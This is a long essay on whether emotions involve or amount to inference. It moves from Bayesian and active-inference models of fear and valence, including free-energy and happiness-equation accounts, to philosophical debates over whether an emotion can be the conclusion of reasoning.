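The bully's approach is equally good evidence of danger in both places, since it is seven times as common in dangerous settings as in safe ones. The results differ because the boy starts from different estimates of the danger. He can therefore be much less afraid in class without having learned anything new about what the approach means.

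The same numbers could describe the veteran at the fair. Suppose bangs are as good a sign of danger as the bully's approach, and her starting estimate of danger should be 2% but is stuck at 20%. When the fireworks start, her estimate will rise to 64%, even if she knows exactly how often bangs go with danger. Teaching her more about bangs might then help less than helping her recognise safe places.

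A calculation that matches someone's behaviour doesn't prove that anything in their brain performs it. The boy might have learned two separate responses, fear in the hallway and calm in the classroom. A better test would be a new combination, such as meeting the bully at the skate park when a teacher happens to be there. If he had a model, he could feel safer the first time this happened, but if he had only the two separate responses, he would have none for this situation.

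Some evidence suggests that rats can estimate hidden states when the outcome is a reward. Neuroscience News' *Brain's Hidden Inference Engine Revealed* describes an experiment in which rats waited for water during richer and poorer periods, with no signal to show which period it was. The rats adjusted their behavior to the period they seemed to be in, but not when researchers silenced the orbitofrontal cortex. A rat can correctly infer that water is scarce without being afraid, so this kind of inference can't be what makes a state fear.

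### Whether the inference is the fear

If a rat comes to fear the sound through mediated learning, its fear at the test results from an earlier association. The rat makes no inference at the test, so its fear can't be one. It is harder to say whether the fear is an inference when the rat, or the boy in the hallway, does work out that there is danger.

Johansen writes that emotion "arises from an internal model in the brain", which suggests that the inference produces the emotion. Gu's account of the circuit suggests the same, because the prefrontal cortex uses the model and then signals the amygdala, which helps produce the defensive response. Silencing the connection between the two regions removed that response. If the rats still expected something bad when they heard the sound, they had made the inference without the usual reaction. Recording from the prefrontal cortex during the silencing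 could show whether its cells still linked the sound with the unpleasant event.

An estimate of danger is not enough for fear. This counts against the view that the rats' expectation was itself the fear and that the silencing had only stopped them from showing it. If the boy's older brother, who boxes, saw the bully coming and also thought there was a 64% chance of a fight, he might look forward to it. To explain why only the younger boy would be afraid, we have to add what a fight would mean for each of them, which is part of appraisal. With that included, the conclusion is much closer to fear, though it still leaves out the racing heart and the urge to run.

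The rats that went to the food cup for A but wouldn't press a lever to hear it may show a similar gap, since they seem to have expected food without finding the sound itself attractive. If fear works the same way, an animal could predict a shock from a sound before the sound became unpleasant. Nobody has shown this, and researchers can't test it by measuring freezing, because a rat might freeze whether or not it found the sound unpleasant.

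The case for counting fear as part of an inference is stronger when the fear lasts. Johansen notes that emotional states can persist and give an animal an internal context for evaluating its surroundings. Suppose the bully chases the boy, and an hour later the boy, still frightened, hears footsteps behind him. His fear might make him start from a 20% chance of danger instead of 2%. The fear would then serve as a premise, though not as the step from the footsteps to the conclusion. Or he might start from 20% just because he remembers the chase, in which case calming him down would not change how dangerous he thought the footsteps were.

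## Models that treat feeling as the result of prediction

According to a group of theories that grew out of Helmholtz's idea of unconscious inference, the brain has to estimate what is happening inside the body, as well as things outside it, such as whether a bully is dangerous. In these theories, emotions depend on the estimates of what is happening inside the body. If that is right, even a sudden fright involves inference.

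### Explaining a racing heart

Interoception is the perception of the body's internal state, such as heartbeat, breathing and hunger. In *Active interoceptive inference and the emotional brain*, Seth and Friston (2016) propose that interoception works by predictive coding, which many neuroscientists think is also how vision works. In predictive coding, higher levels of the brain predict the activity of lower levels. The lower levels send back the difference between the predicted and actual activity, called the prediction error, and the higher levels adjust their predictions to reduce this error.

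How much the brain adjusts its prediction depends on how reliable it takes the prediction and the incoming signals to be. Suppose it predicts 70 heartbeats a minute and the signals from the heart indicate 110. If it gives the signals three times as much weight as the prediction, its new estimate is (1 × 70 + 3 × 110) / 4 = 100. If it gives them equal weight, the estimate is 90.

The brain can also reduce prediction error by changing the body to match the prediction, which is part of what Friston calls active inference. On this account, someone blushes with embarrassment because the brain predicts the bodily effects of blushing and reflexes widen the blood vessels until the prediction comes true.

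Here is how the theory would apply to a pianist who is waiting to go on stage:

1. Her heart speeds up, and the signals from it no longer match the prediction.
2. Several things could explain the mismatch. She has drunk two coffees, she may be about to humiliate herself, and she is about to do something she has wanted to do for years.
3. The context makes some explanations more likely. If she has just spotted a critic who hated her last concert, the threat of humiliation fits well. If she has spotted her old teacher smiling in the front row, the long-awaited chance fits better.
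4. The best explanation leads to further predictions. A threat predicts a tight stomach, for instance, and reflexes help to produce one, which seems to confirm the threat.
5. She feels afraid or excited, depending on which explanation won.

Seth and Friston call the explanations "beliefs", meaning probability distributions that neurons encode and that the pianist need not be aware of. They acknowledged in 2016 that nobody had yet found direct evidence of interoceptive inference.

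Lisa Feldman Barrett gives learned concepts a larger role in her theory of constructed emotion. The pianist starts with core affect, a state that is more or less pleasant and more or less activated. Her brain then categorises this state, in its context, as fear or excitement. According to *Understanding Emotions*, a 2021 review, this categorisation produces an emotional episode. *Putting Emotional Memories in Context* explains that the concepts come from a person's own past and from other people, so a pianist whose teachers called this state "being ready" might feel something different from one who learned to call it stage fright.

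*Free Energy in a Circumplex Model of Emotion* (Pattisapu, Verbelen and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that people can interpret arousal caused by fear as attraction. The finding fits Barrett's theory, but it also fits the simpler idea that arousal from any source strengthens whatever a person feels next.

*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* objects to Barrett's reliance on signals from the body, as it does to Damasio's. It proposes instead that rewards and punishments produce emotions, which give people goals to act on. Barrett's theory could still hold if the brain's predictions about the body mattered more than the body's actual state.

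Neither theory, as described so far, explains why one racing heart feels good and another feels bad. In Barrett's theory, core affect is already pleasant or unpleasant before the brain categorises it. *Metacognitive Feelings*, a 2024 article, suggests that a second family of theories can explain the difference by identifying valence with changes in prediction error.

### Valence as falling free energy

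These theories use a quantity called free energy, which measures how badly a model accounts for what the senses report. The model in question is a generative model, meaning a model of how causes in the world or the body produce sensory signals. Whyte, Corcoran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference*, break it into two parts:

free energy = complexity − accuracy

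Accuracy is higher when the brain's current beliefs make the signals more probable. Complexity is how far those beliefs have moved from the earlier ones. Penalizing complexity makes the brain less likely to overhaul its beliefs to fit noise.

When the brain's beliefs are as good as its model allows, free energy equals surprise, the negative natural logarithm of the signal's probability under the model. A signal with a probability of 50% has a surprise of 0.69, and one with a probability of 5% has a surprise of 3.0.

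Joffily and Coricelli (2013), in *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle*, define valence as the speed at which free energy falls. If it is rising, valence is negative. They also distinguish several emotions by whether the fall or rise is speeding up or slowing down. The numbers below are invented to show how this works:

| Step | Free energy | Valence | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | – | – |
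| 1 | 7 | +1 | Positive, but too early to say which |
| 2 | 4 | +3 | Hope (falling faster) |
| 3 | 2 | +2 | Happiness (falling more slowly) |
| 4 | 3 | −1 | Disappointment (a fall turns into a rise) |
| 5 | 7 | −4 | Fear (rising faster) |
| 6 | 8 | −1 | Unhappiness (rising more slowly) |
| 7 | 6 | +2 | Relief (a rise turns into a fall) |

Free energy is higher at step 7 than at step 4, but valence is positive at step 7 and negative at step 4. So a person can feel good while things still make little sense, as long as they are starting to make more sense. Joffily and Coricelli apply this to magic tricks and say people get the most pleasure from a trick when they understand how it works.

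In Joffily and Coricelli's model, valence also affects how fast the agent learns. Rising free energy suggests that the world has changed, so negative valence makes the agent learn faster from new information, and positive valence makes it learn more slowly. They simulated two agents that had to estimate how often a slot machine paid out over 320 plays. The chance was 50% at first, then switched between 90% and 10% every 20 plays, then returned to 50%. One agent kept a separate estimate of how changeable the machine was, while the other had a simpler model that used valence instead. Both kept up with the changes. When Joffily and Coricelli switched off valence and a constant setting that they call mood, the second agent's estimate settled near 50% and stayed there. They did not test whether people's feelings affect learning in this way.

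Some surprises are pleasant and some predictable events are unpleasant, which is an obvious objection to explaining feeling by prediction. Joffily and Coricelli replace desired states with expected ones, and point out that a rabbit that expected to visit foxes would not survive for long. "Expected" therefore has to cover both what suits an animal and what the animal thinks will happen, which can differ.

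In 2021, Hesp and colleagues proposed that valence follows changes in an agent's confidence in its model of action. According to Pattisapu and colleagues, Hesp's group simulated an agent looking for a reward in a T-shaped maze. Positive valence made the agent take more risks. When the reward moved, valence became negative and the agent explored more cautiously.

The two theories could conflict in the case of a pilot who flies into an unexpected storm and realises that she knows exactly what to do. Joffily and Coricelli's theory implies that she should feel bad because her sensations have become harder to predict, while Hesp and colleagues' theory implies that she should feel good because she has become more confident in her actions. She might feel both, since Joffily and Coricelli allow different levels of the brain's model to have different valences at once, but that flexibility makes their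 theory harder to test.

### An equation for momentary happiness

The best-tested model of this general kind is simpler. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, asked people to choose repeatedly between a certain amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. Every two or three trials, the players rated how happy they were at that moment. The researchers described the ratings with this equation, in which each Σ adds up all the trials so far, from trial 1 to trial t:

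Happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γ^(t−j) CRⱼ + w₂ Σ γ^(t−j) EVⱼ + w₃ Σ γ^(t−j) RPEⱼ

- t is the current trial, and j is each trial up to and including it.
- w₀ is the person's baseline happiness.
- CRⱼ is the certain reward, if the person chose it on trial j, and otherwise 0.
- EVⱼ is the expected value of the gamble, which is its average payout, if the person chose it, and otherwise 0.
- RPEⱼ is the reward prediction error, which is what the gamble paid minus its expected value. It is 0 if the person chose the certain reward.
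- w₁, w₂ and w₃ are weights for how strongly each of these affects the person.
- γ is a forgetting factor between 0 and 1, which makes older trials count for less.

In one trial from a smartphone version, players could take 30 points or gamble on winning either 72 points or nothing. The gamble's expected value is 36, so a win gives a prediction error of +36 and a loss gives −36. Suppose a player has a baseline of 60 on a 100-point scale and invented weights of w₁ = 0.08, w₂ = 0.05 and w₃ = 0.10. On the first trial, the equation gives:

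- Certain reward: 60 + 0.08 × 30 = 62.4
- Gamble and win: 60 + 0.05 × 36 + 0.10 × 36 = 65.4
- Gamble and lose: 60 + 0.05 × 36 − 0.10 × 36 = 58.2

If the gamble had been between 72 and 144 points, its expected value would have been 108. Getting 72 would then give a happiness of 60 + 5.4 − 3.6 = 61.8, lower than when the player won the same 72 points in the original gamble. The effect also fades quickly. With the average forgetting factor of 0.61, the 5.4-point boost in happiness from winning the original gamble shrinks to 3.3 after one more trial and to about 0.5 after five.

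In the first experiment, 26 people played 150 trials. Their money rose from £20 to an average of £28.51, but their happiness did not reliably rise. The equation accounted for an average of 47% of the variation in a person's ratings, though the figure varied a lot between people. Rutledge and colleagues had chosen the weights to fit each person's own ratings, which makes a good fit easier. When they used the weights from this experiment to predict ratings in three others, the typical figure was lower, but still above 23%.

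They then analysed data from 18,420 people who played the smartphone version. They divided the players into 92 groups of 200 and found positive weights for all three terms in every group. FORRT's replication catalogue entry, *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, lists one preregistered replication, which mostly confirmed the results.

What the third term measures is less certain. *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (Blain and Rutledge, 2020) used a game in which the size of a reward was unrelated to its probability. Happiness followed players' errors in predicting how likely a reward was, not the reward prediction error. The errors about likelihood helped players learn what to choose. This result fits the idea that feelings are connected with learning, which is also central to Joffily and Coricelli's theory.

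But surprise alone does not easily explain the gambling results. Winning and losing were equally likely, so each outcome had a surprise of 0.69, yet winning made people happier and losing made them less happy. Joffily and Coricelli would have to say that the player's brain expects to win in the same sense that a rabbit expects not to meet foxes. Pattisapu and colleagues keep preferences separate from beliefs about what will happen. They define valence as how well an outcome matches the agent's preferences, minus how well the agent expected it to match them. This definition can explain the gambling results, but it is close to an ordinary reward prediction error and no longer measures how well the agent's model explains its sensations.

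The happiness equation also gives little support to the idea that feeling requires inference about hidden causes. The players could see both prizes and knew they were equally likely, so calculating the prediction error only requires averaging the two prizes and subtracting that average from the prize received.

### Valence without a generative model

*Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale* (Balduzzi, October 2026) argues that a living thing feels good when its internal signals indicate that it is moving away from death, and bad when they indicate that it is moving towards it. On this account, valence does not require a generative model.

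A table called a Jacobian records how much an animal's actions change when each of its internal settings, such as the strength of a connection between two neurons, changes slightly. The Jacobian's overall size measures how responsive the animal is, and it is zero when the animal is dead. In this model, valence is the rate of change in the logarithm of that size, counting only the change that comes through internal signals such as hunger and pain.

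The logarithm helps explain why food is more pleasant when you are hungry. In Balduzzi's simulated body, an energy reserve E multiplies activity by E / (E + E₀), where E₀ is a constant. If E₀ is 1, a meal that raises the reserve from 1 to 2 raises this factor from 0.50 to 0.67, which increases its logarithm by 0.29. The same meal eaten at a reserve of 10 raises the factor from 0.909 to 0.917, which increases its logarithm by only 0.008.

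When Balduzzi blocked the signal that reported the reserve, the simulated body ran out of energy just as fast, but its valence stayed at zero. Some people with long-standing diabetes similarly lose the warning symptoms of low blood sugar. Lowering the signal artificially gave the body the valence of hunger even though its reserve had not run down.

Predictions can still affect valence in Balduzzi's model, because a forecast of the reserve can be one of the internal signals, but the feeling depends on what the forecast implies for survival. The same forecasting error should therefore feel worse to an animal that is short of energy. Researchers could test this by giving hungry and well-fed animals equally unexpected bad news about food. If the hungry animals felt worse, Joffily and Coricelli could still explain the result by building hunger into what the animal expects, an addition that Balduzzi's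 account doesn't need.

So far the support comes mainly from simulations and from known medical cases that the account can explain. Several of the simulated results follow directly from the definitions, as Balduzzi says. Because the account treats valence as a rate of change, it also makes the risky prediction that pain should not persist while all the signals behind it stay constant. Joffily and Coricelli's definition has a similar problem with misery that stays constant.

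If Balduzzi is right, an animal could feel hunger without inferring what caused it. But the proposal doesn't explain what distinguishes fear from disgust, which are both unpleasant, so inference might still be needed to turn a bad feeling into a particular emotion.

### Result, signal or inference

Barrett, like Seth and Friston, treats an emotion as roughly what the inference produces. In *Simulating Emotions*, a 2019 simulation of how an agent could learn emotion concepts, the agent infers an emotional state. Someone can infer an emotion without the emotion being an inference, just as a doctor can infer that a patient has measles without the measles being an inference. Barrett would reject the comparison because the measles is there before the diagnosis, while on her theory there is no fear until the brain has categorised the state as fear. Even then, the fear would be the outcome of the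 categorising rather than the categorising itself.

Joffily and Coricelli say that valence emerges as the agent estimates other things, without being estimated itself, and then changes how fast the agent learns. Hesp and colleagues also treat valence as feedback, about how far the agent should trust its plans. *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain*, a 2025 paper, gives surprise and curiosity a comparable role in inquiry, where surprise sets off a search for an explanation. In all these models, feeling helps to control inference but isn't a step in it.

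Hinrichs, Albarracin and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Hyperscanning of Affect under Active Inference*, come closest to treating feeling itself as an inference. They describe valence as a continuous inference about whether a person's model of themselves is still coherent. They calculate it by multiplying the error in this self-model by its relevance to the person, then adding a contribution from past feelings. The calculation could equally describe a signal that results from an inference, and they also use valence as a signal that affects what the person does next.

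### From a Bayesian model to an inference

Critics of Bayesian models raise an "as if" objection: the brain may behave as if it were making inferences without having any premises or drawing any conclusions. Similarly, a soap bubble settles into the shape with the smallest surface that can hold the air inside it. A mathematician can describe this shape as the solution to a problem, even though the bubble hasn't solved anything.

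Active inference is especially open to this objection because it can describe so much. Whyte and colleagues call it a framework for modelling behaviour, and say it is novel because it is general, not because it makes unique predictions. They note that even a reflex can fit the framework, so a good fit isn't enough to show that a process is an inference.

*Literal Perceptual Inference* (Kiefer, 2017) discusses a version of the objection from the philosopher Nico Orlandi. Orlandi thinks the early stages of perception are detectors and built-in biases that respond only to their immediate causes. Because they don't represent anything distant or absent, in Orlandi's view they can't serve as premises, even if they lead to rational behaviour.

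Kiefer argues that perceptual inference is inference in the ordinary sense. He uses the philosopher Gilbert Harman's account, in which inference makes a person's view more coherent while changing it as little as possible. He compares this with a neural network that Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski described in 1983. Each unit is on or off and stands for a claim that may be true or false. Connections between units make some claims more likely to be accepted together and others less likely. When the network receives an input, it settles towards a set of claims that fit the input and each other. The formula for the probability that a unit is on has the same form as Bayes' rule. Kiefer concludes that if the brain works roughly this way, it does what Harman described, and that this counts as inference even though people aren't aware of it.

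Kiefer answers Orlandi that the units represent things together, as the dots on a map do. A single dot means little, but its position among the others can make it stand for a particular town. The same system can also represent absent things, for example in dreams. On this view the soap bubble doesn't make inferences, because nothing in its film stands for a claim that could be true or false. Kiefer can therefore reply to the worry that almost anything would count as inference, although he leaves a full theory of representation for elsewhere.

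Kiefer's argument about perception is harder to extend to emotion, for two reasons. First, he accepts that simple inferences from experience may be impossible to distinguish from associations between claims. A racing heart that leads to fear only because the two have often occurred together might then count as an inference, which would make it less interesting to find that emotion involves inference. Second, Kiefer judges inferences by whether they tend to lead to truth, but Seth and Friston say that the brain models the body mainly to regulate it, and that predictions about the body can make themselves true. When the brain causes a blush by predicting one, the prediction works more like an instruction than a conclusion.

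Experiments could help show whether the pianist's brain infers why her heart is racing. Just before volunteers make a speech, researchers could give them a drug that speeds up the heart. If fear depends on inferring the cause of the racing heart, telling the volunteers about the drug should reduce their fear at once, because it gives them another explanation. If fear follows from association, knowing about the drug should make little difference until they have had many harmless experiences of a racing heart.

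Researchers could also make the signals from the heart less reliable. In the example of the heart that seems to beat 110 times a minute, this should move the estimate from 100 towards 90, and researchers could use a Bayesian model to calculate how far. The evidence would be stronger if the model predicted people's mistakes better than simpler models did, and if brain recordings showed separate signals for the prediction, the error and the reliability of each source.

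### From an inference to reasoning

Even if the drug experiment favoured inference, it would not show whether the volunteers made the inference themselves or parts of their brains made it for them. Sun (2025), in *A two-tier model of abduction*, accepts that emotion involves inference at two levels but counts only one of them as reasoning. Abduction is forming a hypothesis to explain something surprising. Sun calls the automatic kind abductive insight and the conscious, controlled kind abductive reasoning. In this model, core affect comes from abductive insight, while categorising it as an emotion such as fear belongs to abductive reasoning.

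By this standard, the pianist's first uneasy feeling is not reasoning. Categorising that feeling as fear is a better candidate, but *Understanding Emotions* describes the brain as categorising signals whether or not the person is paying attention. If most fear arises in that way, most fear does not meet Sun's own test.

Kiefer would set a less strict standard. He thinks inference belongs to the whole person but can be unconscious, as when someone naps during a break from a difficult problem and wakes with the solution. But that person had been trying to solve the problem before falling asleep, whereas the pianist had not set out to explain her heartbeat.

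She could start to ask why her heart is racing. She might wonder whether she is frightened, remember the two coffees, notice that she feels calm about the music, and decide that the coffee is to blame. This is reasoning on almost any account, and it ends in a judgement about the cause.

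## Whether an emotion can be the conclusion of reasoning

The pianist who blames her racing heart on two coffees has used reasoning to reach a judgement about her heart. Suppose she also considers that her agent knew the hostile critic was coming, had promised to warn her about such things, and spoke to her an hour ago without mentioning it. She concludes that he has let her down, and she is angry with him. Her judgement about the agent is clearly a conclusion, but philosophers disagree about whether her anger could be one too.

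### Three views and two links

Judgmentalists, such as Solomon and Nussbaum, hold that emotions are evaluative judgements. On this view, the pianist's anger is her judgement that the agent has wronged her, and she can reach it by reasoning.

Perceptualists, such as Sabine Döring and Christine Tappolet, compare emotions to perceptions. When a dog looks brown to you, you have a reason to believe it is brown, but its looking brown to you is not based on a reason. On this view, fear similarly presents the dog as dangerous and gives you a reason to believe it is, but the fear itself is not based on a reason.

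Emotional inferentialists hold that emotions, like conclusions, are based on reasons and can in turn justify beliefs. Judgmentalists, who identify emotions with judgements, are typically inferentialists, but an inferentialist can also hold that anger is a distinct kind of state based on reasons.

Magalotti (2024), in *Emotional unreliability and epistemic defeat*, divides the process into two links. If a man sees a dog, fears it and comes to believe that it is dangerous, Link 1 runs from the sight of the dog to his fear, and Link 2 from his fear to his belief. Perceptualists and inferentialists agree that Link 2 is reasoning, with the fear as a premise, but they disagree about Link 1. Perceptualists hold that the sight of the dog merely causes the fear, while inferentialists hold that it is also the man's reason for being afraid, so his fear can be rational or irrational depending on how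 good that reason is.

The fear can therefore be a conclusion only if inferentialists are right about Link 1. This is hard to settle by observing which emotions follow which thoughts, because perceptualists accept that beliefs can cause emotions, and even that emotions can vary with a person's evidence. They deny only that the emotion is based on that evidence. So Magalotti looks for a case where the two views have different consequences.

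### Helena's bad temper

The philosopher Catherine Elgin describes a woman called Joan, whose colleague Felix wins a promotion. Joan's envy makes her notice that people call Felix self-assured but call her aggressive, and that they say his first draft shows promise while hers needs work. Magalotti imagines that Joan is angry instead of envious, and that her anger responds to this pattern although she can't identify it. In that case, her anger seems to give her a reason to believe that the decision was unfair.

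Helena works in the same department and has a bad temper. She gets angry when a bus is two minutes late in a snowstorm and when her two-year-old spills his milk, and she knows that her anger is a poor guide to whether anyone has done wrong. She has also seen how the department treats Joan, and she thinks Joan's work is better than Felix's. When she hears about the promotion, she is angry on Joan's behalf. She would not have been angry this time without that history, and only her anger led her to connect its parts. Even now, she might be unable to turn it into an argument.

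According to Magalotti, Helena may still treat her anger as a reason to believe that the department wronged Joan. The argument for inferentialism then runs:

1. Evidence that your emotions of some kind are unreliable doesn't always stop them from justifying your beliefs. Helena is an example.
2. If perceptualists are right, it always does. Once you learn that a red light is shining on a wall, you can't conclude that the wall is red because it looks red. If anger is Helena's only source of justification, her temper is like the red light.
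3. If inferentialists are right, it need not. Helena's justification comes from what she has seen in the department. Her temper is only a reason to doubt how well she reasoned from it.
4. So inferentialism explains Helena's case and perceptualism does not.

Suppose that only 20% of the times Helena gets angry, she is responding to a real wrong. If her anger is her only evidence, there is a 20% chance that the department wronged Joan. If her evidence is instead what she has seen in the department, and that makes it 90% likely that the department wronged Joan, the chance stays at 90% however often she gets angry at other people without good reason.

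Step 3 depends on what people should do when they have reason to doubt their own reasoning. Magalotti discusses a pilot who works out from her gauges that she has enough fuel, then realises that the thin air may be impairing her thinking. The gauges support her conclusion as strongly as before. Some philosophers think she may keep her belief, and others think she has to weigh the gauge readings against the chance that her thinking is impaired. Still others think she has to set the whole calculation aside. By that standard, Helena would have to set her anger aside too. Magalotti replies that this standard is too strict, because a girl who is bad at maths would have to give up every mathematical belief she hadn't learned from someone else.

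The reply is less convincing for Helena than for the girl. The girl can check an answer by working it out again, but Helena may be unable to set out her evidence. Nothing she can inspect distinguishes this anger from her anger at the bus driver, which presumably felt just as justified. Her anger could be well founded even if she isn't entitled to rely on it. Anyone who sees the case this way will reject step 1, which leaves perceptualism with nothing to explain.

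Perceptualists can also accept step 1 and challenge step 2 by saying that Helena's temper weakens her justification without removing it. Magalotti answers that if her anger is her only source of justification and is seriously unreliable, too little justification remains.

A better reply draws on *The perceptual model* (Vahid, 2025). Vahid responds to critics who think an emotion only stands in for the real reasons, which lie in whatever prompted it. He distinguishes the reasons that exist from the reasons a person possesses, and argues that one event can be both an emotional response and the possession of a reason. A perceptualist could say that the department's treatment of Joan was always a reason to think the promotion unfair, but that Helena possessed this reason only when she became angry. Her justification would then depend on how the department treated Joan as well as on her temper.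 Her anger, like the pilot's seeing a gauge, would not be a conclusion.

This reply narrows the gap between the two views. If Helena's justification depends on how the department treated Joan, perceptualists have to explain why her anger isn't based on that treatment. Her anger combines many separate observations, so it is much more like drawing a conclusion than like the pilot getting a single fact from a gauge.

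### From big teeth to danger

If an emotion can be a conclusion, whether it is well supported should be a separate question from whether it fits the facts. Echeverri's *Emotional Justification* gives examples in which the two questions can have different answers. Carlos is afraid of a small spider in his bathroom, although his therapist has told him that most spiders in New York City are harmless. This one happens to be venomous, so his fear fits the facts but is unjustified, like a lucky guess. Youna is elated because a reliable witness has told her that her father's health has improved. Her elation may be justified even if the witness is wrong.

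It is harder to say what the support consists of. The philosophers Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni propose that your fear of a dog is justified if it is based on your awareness of what makes the dog dangerous, such as its big teeth and impulsive behaviour. Echeverri objects that noticing these features does not amount to noticing danger, since some dogs with big teeth are harmless and some move erratically because they are happy. Similarly, someone who knows that a glass contains H2O but has never heard that H2O is water isn't entitled to conclude that the glass contains water.

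An inferentialist could fill the gap with another premise, such as that a dog with big teeth that moves erratically is dangerous in these circumstances. Echeverri asks how you could know this. You can't learn it from your fear, because you need the premise before your fear is justified. If you know it in some other way, you can find out about danger without fear, and it is unclear why anyone should think emotions give us access to value. If you can't know it at all, your fear is never justified.

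The second possibility is less of a problem than it seems. You can tell that milk has gone off by smelling it or by reading the date on the carton, and the smell is still evidence even when there is a date. A child whose parents have taught her that strange dogs bite may later have good reason to fear one. The objection is stronger against fears that nobody has taught us.

Echeverri's own solution relies on emotional dispositions. You look at a gorilla in a zoo and calmly judge that it is dangerous. Then you notice its cage door is open, and you are afraid. Peter, who has fed the gorilla since its mother abandoned it, also notices the open door. He thinks someone might get hurt and rushes to close it, but he isn't afraid. You and Peter make the same judgement about the gorilla but have different emotional dispositions.

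Echeverri argues that a basic emotion such as fear is justified only if you are aware of the relevant facts, are disposed to move from those facts to the emotion, and would experience the step as seamless. An expert birdwatcher identifies a canary from its shape and colour in much the same way. These conditions are not sufficient, since some dispositions are bad. Timid people, for example, often fear harmless things.

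Echeverri presents this as an alternative to inferentialism, but whether it is one depends on what inference requires. Lewis Carroll's regress suggests that people have to take some steps in reasoning without a further premise. Siegel's test is whether the quality of your grounds affects how reasonable the result is, and Echeverri thinks it does. For Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, the step would not be an inference, because a disposition that leads from open cages to fear is not a rule of logic.

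### Deliberating to an emotion

*Deliberative Control and Eliminativism about Reasons for Emotions* defends a more radical position, which is that there are no reasons for emotions at all. The argument has two premises:

1. A fact is a reason for you to have an attitude only if you can deliberate your way to that attitude at least partly on the basis of the fact.
2. Nobody can deliberate their way to an emotion.

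The argument for the first premise is that there can be reasons for beliefs and intentions but not for headaches or indigestion. The proposed explanation is that we can form beliefs and intentions by deliberating, whereas we can only do things that cause or relieve a headache.

The second premise depends on what it means to reach something by deliberating. When you settle whether it rained last night, you form the belief that it rained or that it didn't in that same event. But someone who is afraid because he has to give a conference talk can ask whether it will go badly, whether having to give it is a bad thing, and whether he should be afraid, answer each question with a firm no, and still be afraid. If the fear does go away, that is an effect of his deliberation, as the end of a headache is an effect of deciding to take an aspirin.

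An opponent could say that the frightened speaker faces a further question, whether to be afraid, and hasn't settled it until the fear is gone. Weak-willed people may seem to be in a similar position. A woman can be fully persuaded that she should give to charity without intending to, and it is natural to say she hasn't settled whether to give. The eliminativist replies that she would form the intention if she wanted to give, but the frightened speaker already wants to stop being afraid and can't.

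The second premise is plausible, and it matters more here than the eliminativist's conclusion. If it is true, nobody reaches an emotion the way the brother in the piano example reached his judgement about his sister. But the premise is about deliberation, which is only one kind of inference. In Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's example, you come to believe that your roommate is home without asking yourself anything. An emotion might result from an inference like that. It would still differ from a belief, which you could also have reached by deliberating.

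### Reasons for feeling and arguments for feeling

In *Emotions and their Reasons*, Silva (2022) rejects the idea that reasons for emotions depend on deliberation. Some philosophers, including Tappolet, hold that people respond to reasons through their emotions as long as they would distrust an emotion whenever they had reason to. Silva thinks this standard fails for what Alison Jaggar called outlaw emotions. For example, a housewife may be content with her life and believe in the value of what she does, but become angry about being confined to the home. Her beliefs seem to give her a reason to distrust her anger. If she ignores them, she isn't monitoring herself properly. If she deliberates, she will probably side with her beliefs, even though her anger may be a response to something real.

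Silva concludes that her confinement can be a reason for anger directly, whatever she would decide on reflection. These affective reasons, as Silva calls them, are unlike both reasons for belief and reasons for action:

- Many different values can count in favour of an action. You might go to the opera for the music, for the company or to impress someone. Only an offence can count in favour of anger, and only a danger in favour of fear.
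- The benefits of an action are reasons for doing it, but the benefits of an emotion are not reasons for feeling it. Anger might help you to get your way, and that gives you a reason to fake it. Reasons for belief are similar, because it may comfort you to believe that your cat is alive, but this is no evidence that it is.
- You can suspend judgement when the evidence is unclear, but there is no such thing as suspending anger. You either feel it or you don't.

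Silva explains differently why there are no reasons for headaches. A headache, unlike anger, doesn't take a stance on anything. The eliminativist would answer that it is enough to call emotions fitting or unfitting. On this view, if a man's girlfriend has been completely honest with him, his jealousy is unfitting, and we don't need to add that he has reasons against it. This part of the dispute may be largely about the word "reason". Silva doesn't claim that anyone can deliberate their way to anger, and responding to a reason isn't always inferring from it. The child who is sad because she lost her toy has a reason to be sad, but she hasn't worked anything out.

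Hitchcock (2026), in *Arguments for and against Emotions*, comes closer to treating emotions as conclusions. He points out that people often argue for emotions, as when a driver complains that the car in front signalled left only after the light turned green and adds, "How infuriating!" People also argue against emotions. For example, a notice about a fire alarm test explains that the alarms will ring on and off and asks people not to be alarmed.

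Logicians usually say that a conclusion follows if the premises can't be true while the conclusion is false. That standard doesn't apply to emotions, because "How infuriating!" is neither true nor false. Hitchcock proposes that an expression of emotion follows from a description of a situation if the description meets the general condition for that emotion. Surprise requires something unexpected, anger an injustice, and fear a danger. An argument against an emotion can show that its condition isn't met, as the fire alarm notice does. Other arguments are about what the emotion would achieve, as when someone tells you not to get angry with a waiter because it won't make him more helpful. This resembles the considerations that Silva excludes, since it doesn't address whether the waiter has wronged you.

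Hitchcock objects to treating the driver's conclusion as the statement "I am furious", because an expression of emotion can be justified even if the speaker doesn't feel the emotion. In Plato's *Phaedo*, for example, Socrates exclaims at how surprising it is that pleasure and pain so often follow one another. He was 70 years old and had spent his life asking questions, so he may well have noticed this long before and not have been surprised, but his exclamation could still be justified.

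This point also limits what Hitchcock's examples can prove about emotions. If "How infuriating!" can follow from the premises when nobody is furious, the conclusion is an expression of fury and not the fury itself. Hitchcock says that a friend can accept the driver's argument by recognising that the irritation is legitimate, without feeling it. The friend has then drawn a conclusion about an emotion, which is what the eliminativist thinks everyone does in such cases.

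### Fear on a glass bridge

A woman is about to cross a glass bridge over a canyon. She has read the engineers' tests and judges that the bridge is perfectly safe, but she is still afraid. Philosophers call an emotion recalcitrant when it persists even though the person judges it unwarranted. The eliminativist's second premise relies on such emotions, and they have also been the basis of the main objection to judgmentalism.

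If fearing the bridge is judging it to be dangerous, the woman judges both that the bridge is dangerous and that it is not. Recalcitrant emotions are common, and it seems implausible that everyone who has one is contradicting themselves. Judgements also tend to change easily with new information, while fear of heights does not. One judgmentalist reply, from Solomon, is that a man who thinks flying is safe may be afraid of something else, the prospect of flying. Another is that people can make conflicting judgements about one thing if they think of it in two different ways. The woman might judge that the structure in the engineers' report is safe and that this sheet of glass under her feet is not.

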